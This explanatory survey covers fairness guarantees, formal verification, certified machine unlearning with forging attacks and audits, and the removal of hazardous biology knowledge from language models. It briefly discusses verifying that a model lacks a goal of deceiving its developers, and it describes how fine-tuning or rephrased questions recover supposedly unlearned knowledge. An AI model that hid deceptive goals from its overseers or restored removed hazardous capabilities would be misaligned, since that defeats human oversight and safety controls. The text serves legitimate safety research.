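The algorithm first splits the data in two. It trains a single candidate model on one part and uses the other for a safety test, which computes a high-confidence upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or below, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The safety test resembles the equivalence test for a finished model, and the developer has to aim for a gap below the limit to pass it. With the same 5-point margin as in that example and 1,000 people per group, a candidate passes only if its measured gap is at most about 1.4 points. With 10,000 per group, it can pass with a gap of 3.9 points. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the training stage predict whether each possible model would pass, so that it can choose an accurate model whose gap is far enough below the limit.

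The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable model, counting "no solution found" as acceptable. With δ = 0.05, each run has at most a 5% chance of returning an unacceptable model, but more than 5% of the models returned can be unacceptable. Suppose 100 lenders run the algorithm and every candidate is slightly over the limit. About 95 lenders get no model, and the other five or so all get unfair ones.

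In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability. In a second experiment, the researchers predicted which students would average above 3.0, and tested the predictions under five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness methods, including Fairlearn, each exceeded the allowed level of unfairness too often under at least one definition, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five.

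The framework also works for measures unrelated to fairness. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm for adjusting insulin doses was penalised for causing low blood sugar but still often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

Some versions rely on an approximation, such as treating an average as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call these *quasi-Seldonian*, because the assumption behind the guarantee is reasonable but not strictly true.

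An algorithm that never returned a solution would satisfy the guarantee. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proves that, for a related Seldonian algorithm, the probability of returning a solution approaches one as the amount of data grows, assuming, among other things, that an acceptable solution exists.

### Choosing the ceiling in advance

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. Its method, FRG, limits the gap of any classifier built on a representation, as FARE does. The user sets the limit and the confidence level, and may get no solution, as with a Seldonian algorithm. The encoder can be a neural network.

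FRG trains an encoder on one part of the data, then trains a separate adversary to predict the protected attribute S from the finished representation. It measures the gap between groups in the adversary's predictions Ŷ on the held-out part. For two groups, this gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), so the adversary with the largest covariance also has the largest gap. If the upper bound on the gap exceeds the limit, FRG stops, because testing more encoders on the same held-out data would raise the chance that one passes by chance.

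In the experiments, FRG met its target of keeping the gap below the limit in at least 90% of runs, and it returned a solution at least 90% of the time. Four of the six other methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE also stayed within the limits, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the limits Luo and colleagues wanted. But each experiment had only 20 runs, and even a method that never failed in them could have a failure rate of up to 14%.

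The theorem behind FRG assumes the best possible adversary, but the experiments use a trained neural network instead. If a stronger adversary exists, the true worst-case gap can exceed the certified one, however much test data the developer collects. FARE's cells avoid this problem. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) describes an earlier version of FRG that avoided the assumption by bounding how much information the representation carries about the attribute. That bound was so conservative that, with a permitted gap of 20 points, the actual gap stayed near zero and predictions got worse. Loosening the bound made the method more useful but removed the formal guarantee.

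### Checking every possible input

FARE and FRG make statistical claims about a population. *Formal verification* instead tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, with no sampling error. For a network f that receives a protected attribute s and other features x, the property is

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x and every pair of values s and s′.

Computer scientists call this *individual fairness*. It means that the network's decisions have no direct causal dependence on the attribute.

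Trying every input is rarely possible. One small credit model has more than 435 trillion possible applicants. Verifiers therefore pass whole ranges of inputs through the network at once. In a small example from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a network takes u between 0 and 8 and v between −1 and 1. It computes u + 6v and u − 6v, replaces any negative result with zero, and subtracts a tenth of each from 1. Each intermediate result is then between 0 and 14, so the output must lie between 1 − 2.8 = −1.8 and 1.

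This range is correct but too wide. The two intermediate results cannot both be 14, because a large v raises one and lowers the other. The network's lowest possible output is −0.6, so the output always stays above −1, but a verifier using the wide range could not prove this. Such overestimates build up from layer to layer, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) reduces the error by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges. Its example is a hiring network that receives an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and gender. There are 30 combinations of score and experience, each with a female and a male version. An applicant is hired if the network's output is above zero.

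1. Compute one range of outputs for all the women and another for all the men. At first, both ranges include positive and negative numbers, so the result is undecided.
2. Split the feature that most affects the output, in this case the interview score, into 1–3 and 4–5.
3. Repeat the calculation for each part. For scores of 4 and 5, the outputs lie between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. The network hires all of them, so gender makes no difference for these 12 combinations, or 40% of the total.
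4. Split the undecided part again. A score of 3 also passes, which adds another 20%.
5. Continue until every part is decided or the program reaches a preset limit. In parts that are still undecided after many splits, sample pairs to look for a counterexample.

This network does have a counterexample. The network's output is "hire" for a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but "reject" for a man with the same record.

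Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks trained on banking, credit, income and reoffending data, the largest with 10,000 hidden neurons. An earlier tool could handle only about 100 neurons. They found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so none was fair over its whole input range. They could certify between 19% and 99.8% of inputs, depending on the network. These percentages give every combination of features equal weight, including combinations that no real person has. A network certified on 95% of inputs could still treat far more than 5% of actual applicants unfairly.

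Most verifiers check an easier property called *robustness*, which means that small changes to a given input cannot change the output. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) explains that individual fairness concerns the entire input space, so checking only near chosen inputs is not enough. The usual solution is to join two copies of the network, give them the same x but different values of s, and check whether their outputs can differ. When Kim and colleagues gave such a pair to a leading robustness verifier, it found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at certifying fairness.

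The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows the field's progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the two vision transformers, which share their basic design with modern language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because most of the benchmark questions concern small ranges of inputs. The 2026 version of the competition's standard language for writing properties is the first that can describe two copies of the same network.

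A verifier's proof also depends on assumptions. Many verifiers assume a network uses exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so an input very close to a decision boundary may be classified differently in practice. Verifiers can also have bugs. The verifier competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

### Building the property in

Verification does not repair a network that fails. Ma and colleagues' repair method, ProF, starts from selected applicants whom the network treats unfairly. For each applicant, it considers the group of everyone who differs only in the protected attribute or, if the developer wishes, slightly in other features too. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that people in the same group get similar representations, then uses an optimisation solver to find changes to the last layer that provably give them all the same decision.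 Measured unfairness over the whole input space fell by 93% on average, but the proof covers only these groups.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, instead start from a network that a verifier has already proved fair. They note that the same verifier had proved 19 of 25 commonly used trained classifiers unfair and left the other 6 undecided. Their untrained networks, with small random weights, all passed within 40 minutes. During training, they randomly replace some people's protected attribute with another value, at a rate chosen so that the updates should not favour any group.

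The trained networks gave the same answer for every value of the protected attribute on all the test data. Zhang and Sun's theorem shows that each update preserves fairness only on average and approximately, for small steps. Small errors could accumulate over thousands of updates, so the theorem does not make a final verification unnecessary, contrary to what Zhang and Sun say. Running the verifier on the finished network would show whether it is fair, provided the verifier returned a conclusive result.

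Training for provable independence lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 80.8% to 80.2% across nine combinations of dataset and attribute. The largest loss was on reoffending data, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. On data about law students, the ordinary network relied heavily on gender, but its use of gender added almost no accuracy. Changing the stated gender altered its prediction in 74% of cases, yet removing this dependence lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

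Making a network verifiable can reduce its accuracy much more when it restricts the network's design. The designers of the competition's vision transformers made them verifiable by using only two or three layers, replacing one standard component, and training the networks to resist small changes to the image. The resulting networks sorted pictures into ten categories with 60% and 62% accuracy, whereas ordinary networks score well above 90% on this task.

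A developer who only wants individual fairness can simply leave the protected attribute out of the inputs. Changing the attribute then cannot change the output, and the proof takes one line. Verification is more useful if somebody else trained the model, if the attribute has to remain an input, or if the property must also hold for people whose incomes or ages differ slightly. But none of these proofs accounts for proxies, so the lender in the invented town would pass despite its 12-point gap.

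### From an input column to a goal

The fairness property can be stated briefly because the protected attribute is a column in the data. A developer can list the attribute's values, switch between them and check whether the output stays the same. Properties about the outside world are harder to write down.

One of the competition's benchmarks has a network steer a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Nobody can define in pixels which images show a taxiway from two metres left of the centre line. The designers therefore attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent the surroundings. A verifier can then check whole ranges of positions and headings. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

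Proving that a model lacks a goal is harder still, because a goal is not an input column that can be changed. If a model has learned to deceive its developers when it expects to get away with it, that tendency is in its weights. No two inputs differ only in the goal, so comparing two copies of the network does not help. Someone would have to define which outputs count as pursuing the goal in every situation the model might face. The definition would have to account for context, since the same sentence may be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another. Even with a definition, the verifier would have to handle language models thousands of times larger than the biggest network in the competition, and check them over all possible text rather than small ranges of inputs.

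Under the Seldonian framework, the user needs only a way to recognise and score the bad behaviour in individual cases, not a formal definition of it. A developer could therefore use the framework to limit how often a chatbot gives answers that reviewers judge deceptive. The guarantee would cover only conversations like those in the test data, and only if the reviewers can spot the deception. Thomas and colleagues state that the framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

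## Removing the influence of training data

Training mixes the influence of one customer's record with everyone else's throughout the model's weights, so a company that has agreed to delete the record cannot simply remove its influence from the trained model.

The surest way to honour the request is *exact unlearning*. The company discards the model, deletes the forget set and retrains from scratch. The new model has no historical dependence on the deleted records because they were not used to train it. But training a large network even once is expensive, and deletion requests keep arriving.

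*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed for retraining. It splits the data into *shards*, trains one network on each and combines their outputs. When a customer asks for deletion, the company retrains only the network whose shard held that customer's record. With 20 shards, one deletion takes a twentieth of the original training computation. But 20 deletions scattered at random affect about 13 shards on average, so the saving shrinks quickly when requests come in bulk. Accuracy can also fall, because each network learns from only a twentieth of the data.

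Both methods need a list of the examples to delete. Developers seldom have such a list for a fact or skill that a language model could have learned from thousands of documents.

### A guarantee with two numbers

*Approximate unlearning* changes the existing weights instead of retraining from scratch. Some methods are rules of thumb, such as raising the model's loss on the forget set, or training further on the retained data in the hope that the forget set's influence fades. *Certified unlearning* methods come with a proof that bounds how much of that influence remains.

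Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, define it by comparing two random models. U is the result of training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set. R is the result of some reference procedure that receives only the retained data. The method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε·Pr(R ∈ S) + δ and Pr(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε·Pr(U ∈ S) + δ.

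Suppose a test inspects a model to determine whether it was ever trained on the forgotten data, and let S be the set of models that test positive. If 5% of reference models falsely test positive, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the test can detect the forgotten data at most e^0.1 × 5% ≈ 5.5% of the time. This bound holds for any test, including those not yet invented.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The same test could detect the data at most 13.6% of the time at ε = 1, and at most 99.4% of the time at ε = 5. The other number, δ, allows for rare failures. A procedure that completely removed the influence of the customer's record, but published the record once in a million runs, could still satisfy the definition with δ equal to one millionth.

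Certified methods usually get their guarantee from random noise. Take a model with a single weight and no randomness in training. Retraining would give the value r, and a cheap update gives u, which is known to lie within Δ of r. The company adds noise z with a density proportional to exp(−ε|z|/Δ) and releases the sum. For any released value v, the density after unlearning divided by the density after retraining with the same noise is

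exp(ε(|v − r| − |v − u|)/Δ) ≤ e^ε,

because |v − r| and |v − u| differ by at most |r − u|, which is at most Δ. This gives the guarantee with δ = 0.

Proving the bound Δ is the hard part. If the loss is a suitably convex function of the weights, it has a single lowest point, and deleting a few examples can move that point only slightly. Neural networks have many low points, and a small change in the data can send training to a different one. Most certified methods therefore assume convexity or a unique best model, though a handful of recent ones do not. One of these, model clipping, repeatedly shrinks the weights into a small ball and adds noise, until they can retain little information about their starting values. It then trains the model normally on the retained data. This cannot weaken the guarantee because it does not use the forgotten data.

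The definition covers forgetting and not usefulness. A method that always returned the same worthless model would satisfy it perfectly.

### What the weights can show

A customer who receives the new weights might hope to check them for traces of the old record. Thudi and colleagues argued that no inspection of the weights can prove that the company left the record out. Their argument runs as follows:

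1. Many approximate methods define success by the weights. A model counts as having forgotten an example if training without that example could have produced the same weights.
2. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples at each step. The batch affects the weights only through its average gradient.
3. Two different batches can have the same average gradient. Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)², so the gradient is w − x. The batch of 2 and 4 has an average gradient of w − 3, and so does the batch of 1 and 5.
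4. A training run that used the example can therefore match, step by step, a run that did not. Both end with identical weights.
5. By the definition in the first premise, a model that did train on the example may already count as having forgotten it. The company could leave the weights alone and announce that it had complied.

The same argument applies to training logs. In a scheme called *proof of learning*, the company records the weights and the batch at every step, and a verifier recomputes each step to check whether it leads to the next recorded weights. A dishonest company can take its genuine log and replace the batches that contained the deleted record with others that produce nearly the same step. The log will then appear to describe a run that never used the record. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is that it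 ran a particular unlearning algorithm that outsiders were able to check.

The third premise is exact for the toy model and approximate for real ones. If the gradients of single examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average is at least t from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bt²). Large batches therefore tend to have nearly the same average gradient, whatever examples they contain. In an experiment on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, one step on substitute batches of 1,000 images produced weights about 10⁻⁶ away from the recorded ones.

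### How close a substitute can get

Whether 10⁻⁶ is small enough depends on how accurately a genuine log can be reproduced. Computers round when they add, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so recomputing even a genuine step rarely gives an identical result. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences for four networks and compared them with the errors that forging leaves.

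At standard 32-bit precision on the same hardware, the noise never exceeded about 10⁻⁶, and for the digit network it was closer to 10⁻⁸. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise, so a verifier who knows the normal noise level would catch the forgery immediately.

Replacing a single example in a large batch is easier, and this is the case that applies to one customer's deletion request. The errors here ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise. With a coarser 16-bit number format, some errors were no larger than the noise. Substitution worked best for examples that the model already predicted well, since these hardly affect the training step. But the customer's record recurs in every pass through the data, including the early ones, when its influence is large, and a false log has to pass the check each time.

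The verifier also has to choose a tolerance. If it measures noise of 10⁻⁸ on its own processor and allows nothing more, it would reject a genuine log from a different model of processor, which can show errors of 10⁻⁶. A looser tolerance would accept genuine logs but make forgery easier. In an earlier paper, Baluta and colleagues avoided the choice by requiring zero error, and proved that existing forging methods cannot achieve it. Suliman and colleagues reply that zero error is realistic only if the verifier has the original hardware and software.

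The example with 2 and 4 is misleadingly easy because it has only one weight, so a substitute has only one average to match. The digit network has 61,706 weights, and an exact substitute has to match the average gradient for all of them at once. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues proved that no exact substitute exists for a batch of one example. For larger batches there can be infinitely many, but only if the examples may contain arbitrary numbers. Real images have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and a definite label. Nobody knows an efficient way to find exact substitutes that meet these conditions, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that none exists.

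Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare approximate substitutes are. Under mild smoothness conditions, the volume of data points whose gradient lies within ε of a given one shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the tolerance (not the privacy parameter), d is the number of features in a data point, and r is the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times tighter shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion. A forger who samples from an ordinary, spread-out distribution will almost never find a substitute, and one who constructs a substitute may produce abnormal-looking data.

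This result has little bearing on datasets with near-duplicates. If two customers have almost identical records, retraining without the first would produce almost the same model, because the second is still there. An honest company may therefore have little to change. This follows clearly from the definition of unlearning, though a customer may not expect it.

### Proving which computation ran

A verifier who can't trust a log can ask for a cryptographic proof. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the model's developer first publishes *commitments* to its dataset and model, which are short codes that fix the contents without disclosing them. It then proves that running the stated training algorithm on the committed data produces the committed model. After a deletion request, it retrains without the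 record and issues a new proof.

Correct arithmetic is not enough, because a company that chooses its own batches can run every step correctly on substitutes it selected to imitate the deleted record. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by drawing the batches with a *verifiable random function*, whose output nobody can manipulate and anyone can check. Random batches don't help against near-duplicates, so the company must also prove how similar each example's effect on the weights is to that of the deleted record. This check flags suspiciously similar examples, but it cannot distinguish a forger's planted copy from another customer's honest record.

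The proof also covers only what the company committed to. It cannot rule out that the company has a second copy of the old model, or that the deleted record entered the dataset again in altered form. Thudi and colleagues, who proposed verifiable computation as a remedy, similarly noted that it would need controls on where the data came from. They also expected checking to take more resources than ordinary users have, and suggested that a trusted regulator could do it instead.

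Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, instead require that the model's output reveal little about whether an input came from the retained data alone or from the retained and forgotten data mixed together. An auditor can check this with the released model and the original dataset, without knowing what a retrained model would have looked like. But the requirement concerns only what the model reveals, so a company could meet it without retraining.

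The replies do not refute the core of the argument by Thudi and colleagues. Weights alone cannot prove that a company left a record out, and neither can a training log if the company controls the batches and the verifier tolerates some error. This would remain true even if forging were very difficult, because the weights do not list the data used to train them.

The stronger claim that the logs "carry no information of what dataset was used" is wrong. Another dataset could have produced the same weights, but that does not make it a likely source. If a chatbot outputs a customer's sixteen-digit account number, that number was almost certainly in its training data. Weights can therefore be good evidence that a model was trained on a record, even though they cannot prove that it was not.

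The argument does not defeat certified unlearning either, which compares the outcomes of two procedures rather than two sets of weights. Thudi and colleagues note that a forger could adjust how often it samples each substitute batch so that even the distribution of models matches. But the forger needs the deleted record to know what to imitate, whereas the reference procedure uses only the retained data. As Thudi and colleagues say, a certificate still needs evidence that the company ran the certified algorithm.

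### Guessing what the model forgot

An auditor who can run the unlearning procedure can test it directly. Sarmasarkar and colleagues train a model on data that include a random selection of batches, apply the unlearning method to those batches, and then use the resulting model to guess which batches were selected. If unlearning works, the guesses should be little better than chance.

To turn correct guesses into a statement about ε, suppose there are six batches and the procedure trains on three of them and then forgets them. There are 20 possible trios, all equally likely. Say the auditor names a particular trio with probability p when it is the right one. With δ = 0, the guarantee puts the final model within a factor e^ε of the same reference model whichever trio was used, so any two trios lead to models within a factor e^(2ε) of each other. The auditor must therefore name that trio with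 probability at least e^(−2ε)p when the truth is any of the other 19. The chance that the named trio is correct is at most

p / (p + 19e^(−2ε)p) = e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

The chance of naming the right trio in one run is 5% at ε = 0, 6% at ε = 0.1 and 74% at ε = 2. At ε = 2, an auditor would name the right trio in all of ten independent runs only about 5% of the time, and less often at any smaller ε. An auditor who does so can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2. The actual method also gives credit for partly correct guesses and lets the auditor abstain on batches it is unsure of.

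The method extends *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023). By that paper's calculation, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 imply an ε of at least 2.675. To make good guesses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues first run training and unlearning many times with known forget sets, and record the final model's confidence on each example when that example was in the forget set and when it was not. Their auditor also knows the initial weights and the order of the data.

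They applied it to a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, and to one that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the lower bounds on ε, for photographs that they chose to forget at random:

| Method | Proof | Photographs | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |
| Rewind-to-delete | Yes | Very small | Not tested |
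| Further training on retained data | No | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Raising the loss on forgotten data | No | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Alternating between the two | No | About 100 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| Hessian-based update | Only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.2 |

The bounds for methods without a valid proof were often above 50 to 60 on the photographs, but much lower on Shakespeare. The Hessian-based update, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change if the data were removed, scored worst. Its proof is for convex losses and does not apply to this network, so a developer who relied on the proof without checking its conditions would have been badly misled.

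An ε of 80 does not mean that the auditor could reliably identify any one photograph, even though ε = 5 is already close to no protection. In these tests, each photograph was its own batch, and the auditor guessed on about 3,000 of the 4,500. By the theorem, a bound of 80 corresponds to about 66% correct guesses, and a bound of 142.5 to about 71%. The guarantee covers the whole forget set of 2,250 photographs at once, so weak evidence about each one adds up to a very large ε.

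The gap between methods with and without proofs is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the tests differed. For the methods with proofs, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used six batches of 750 photographs, arguing that the added noise would hide anything smaller. With six batches, even 100 perfect runs could not have shown an ε above about 3.2. When they tried larger batches on the method that raises the loss on forgotten data, its bound fell from as much as 90 with single photographs to at most 1.3 with batches of 500. Model clipping's score of about 0 is still encouraging, since the auditor did no better than chance on a test with some power, but it is not directly comparable with 80.

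Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier saved model, trains it on the retained data and adds noise. It also had the advantage that the original network had learned little to forget. The method's proof requires every training step to use the whole dataset, and under this restriction that network reached only about 4% accuracy.

The bounds are also limited because the theorem behind them covers only δ = 0, while the proofs for these methods allow a small positive δ. A version of the theorem exists for positive δ, but it becomes too weak to be useful with thousands of guesses.

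An audit can refute a claimed guarantee with a high score but can't establish one, because each score comes from one way of guessing applied to one dataset, and a better guesser might score higher. The Hessian-based update scored 142.5 when the forgotten photographs were a random sample and only 10 when they came mostly from classes of their own. Running only the second test would have underestimated the leak more than tenfold. Even on two simple, mathematically tractable problems, methods certified at ε = 5 produced audit bounds of only 0.3 and 1.5.

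### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from audits

Differential privacy, which the reusable holdout applies to test data, has the same structure and has been audited for longer. It uses the inequality from certified unlearning, but compares training with and without one person's data. A model trained this way with a small ε hardly depends on any individual, so a deletion request from one person requires no further work. The protection weakens for groups. With ε = 0.1 per person and δ = 0, the guarantee for 50 people who request deletion together is only ε = 5.

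The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the total at every step. A proof about this procedure gives an upper bound on ε. An audit gives a lower bound, because any test for one person's data must satisfy

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ,

as Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*. If the proof is right and the program follows it, the true ε lies between the two bounds. If the audit's lower bound comes out above the proof's upper bound, something is wrong with the proof or the program.

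Training programs have repeatedly provided less privacy than claimed. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) audited an open-source training program with a claimed ε of 0.21 and found that the true value was above 2.79. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.21 means that a test can detect one added example at most 1.2 times as often as it gives a false alarm, but the audit found a ratio of more than 16.

Audits also miss errors. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes programs with a claimed ε of 1.27 that added too little noise. The best analysis detected the error when the true ε was 1.57, but older analyses found no violation even at 2.17. Running the procedure many times on the most revealing pair of datasets brings the audit's lower bound close to the true ε. Audits based on a single training run need less computation, but according to *How Well Can Differential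 Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), their bounds, though valid, can be loose.

An auditor who can look inside the program can find errors more easily. Cebere and colleagues run the program on two datasets that differ by one person, using the same random numbers, and compare the intermediate results. A privacy proof assumes a maximum effect that one person can have before the program adds noise. If the measured effect is larger, the program violates that assumption, and the comparison shows where. They checked 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. They also warn that a zero-knowledge proof would not have caught a mistake in the theory, because it shows only that the program followed its specification, not that the specification is private.

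Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a mistake in the standard analysis of DP-SGD. The usual proof covers the noisy *sum* of the gradients in a batch, but many programs release an *average*, and some of them divide the sum by the number of examples in that batch. Suppose a batch has 100 examples without a certain person and 101 with them. Dividing by 101 instead of 100 makes the noise about 1% smaller. This difference is undetectable in a single weight, but in a model with a million weights, an adversary who knows the rest of the data can estimate the size of the noise to within about 0.07%, which is precise enough to reveal whether the person was in the batch.

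Dividing by the expected batch size, which depends on the size of the whole dataset, can leak in the same way. Audits of four published training methods, three of which rely on Meta's Opacus library, measured more leakage than the proof for the sum allows. The audits used small datasets because a tight audit at realistic scale would take too much computation. The proof for the sum is still correct but does not cover a program that releases the average.

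## Removing knowledge from language models

A developer who wants a chatbot to lack the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon has no list of training examples to delete. A model can also infer facts that no document states. For example, if a developer deleted every sentence that gives the founding year of the World Health Organization, a model could still work out 1948 from an article about the organization's fiftieth anniversary in 1998.

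Certified unlearning has no clear model to compare the finished one with, because nobody can say exactly which documents to exclude from the comparison model's training data. Excluding only the documents that state a fact leaves in those that imply it, while excluding everything that might help someone infer it would remove much of ordinary biology.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without mentioning documents. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the organisation dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The knowledge is gone if

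I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

meaning that the final weights carry no information about the answer. They would then have had the same distribution if the other answer had been true. Nobody can rerun history with a different founding year, so in practice researchers look for traces of the knowledge in the model they have.

Most work on removing dangerous knowledge from language models tests for that knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Random guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a score somewhat above 25% is weak evidence that a model has this knowledge.

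### Changing a finished model

The methods that need the least computation start from a trained model, a *forget set* of text about the unwanted topic and a *retain set* of ordinary text. *Gradient ascent* raises the model's loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure can always raise it further by doing more damage to the model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Qwen3.5, an openly downloadable model, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 25.0% on the WMDP biology questions, but also from 82.4% to 28.1% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. A variant called *gradient difference* limits the damage by also training the model to keep its loss low on the retain set.

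*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's internal representations instead. At one chosen layer, it minimises

E_forget‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α·E_retain‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

Here h(t) is the representation of a token t (a word or part of a word), h₀(t) is the original model's representation of it, u is a random direction fixed in advance, and c and α are constants. The forget term pushes the representations of hazardous text towards a meaningless point, which leaves later layers little useful information. The retain term keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. On Qwen3.5, RMU cut biology accuracy to 44.1% and left MMLU at 82.4%.

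Studies from 2024 had already found that such results do not last. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used RMU to remove biology from Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Its accuracy on biology exam questions fell from 69.6% to 13.6%, which is below chance because the model often failed to give an answer. They then fine-tuned it on general web text, and accuracy returned to 69.5%. In most of their experiments, 100 training steps were enough. That small amount of unrelated text could not have retaught the model biology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

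Sometimes the knowledge could be recovered without further training. After unlearning with a method based on gradient ascent, Llama 3 answered 3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, but 37% when Doshi and Stickland changed how they asked them. The method had also cut its MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 51.2%, even though it left biology knowledge in the model.

### Relearning as a measurement

One way to test for surviving knowledge is to retrain the model on the forgotten material. If it learns the material faster than a model that never knew it, some of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. But developers rarely have such a comparison model, and without one, a tester cannot tell how much of the recovered accuracy comes from surviving knowledge and how much from the retraining itself.

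Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, 628 questions in their experiments.
4. Test it on the remaining 157. Someone who knew none of the facts would learn nothing about these from the other 628, so accuracy clearly above chance must come from knowledge that the unlearning had hidden.

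They report a *recovery rate*, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning reduced accuracy on other topics by no more than 5%. Perfect removal would not bring the rate to zero, because guessing still gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, for example, the rate would be about 42%.

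The results were different for knowledge the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, fine-tuned the model on these facts and then applied unlearning methods to remove them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. A developer who tests an unlearning method on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on pretraining knowledge, although this finding comes from a single dataset.

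### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Knowledge that a model never learned cannot be hidden in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a list that a language model extracted from papers on biological threats. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two such terms and stay in the training data.
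2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the unwanted topic.

The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the total. Neither version caused a measurable loss of ability outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps. The models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid the other protections.

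In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much, since anyone able to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. Finding good text to train on may be harder, since creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000. The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the model trained on unfiltered data got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, so the experiment does not show how well filtering works on a model that can work out missing facts by reasoning.

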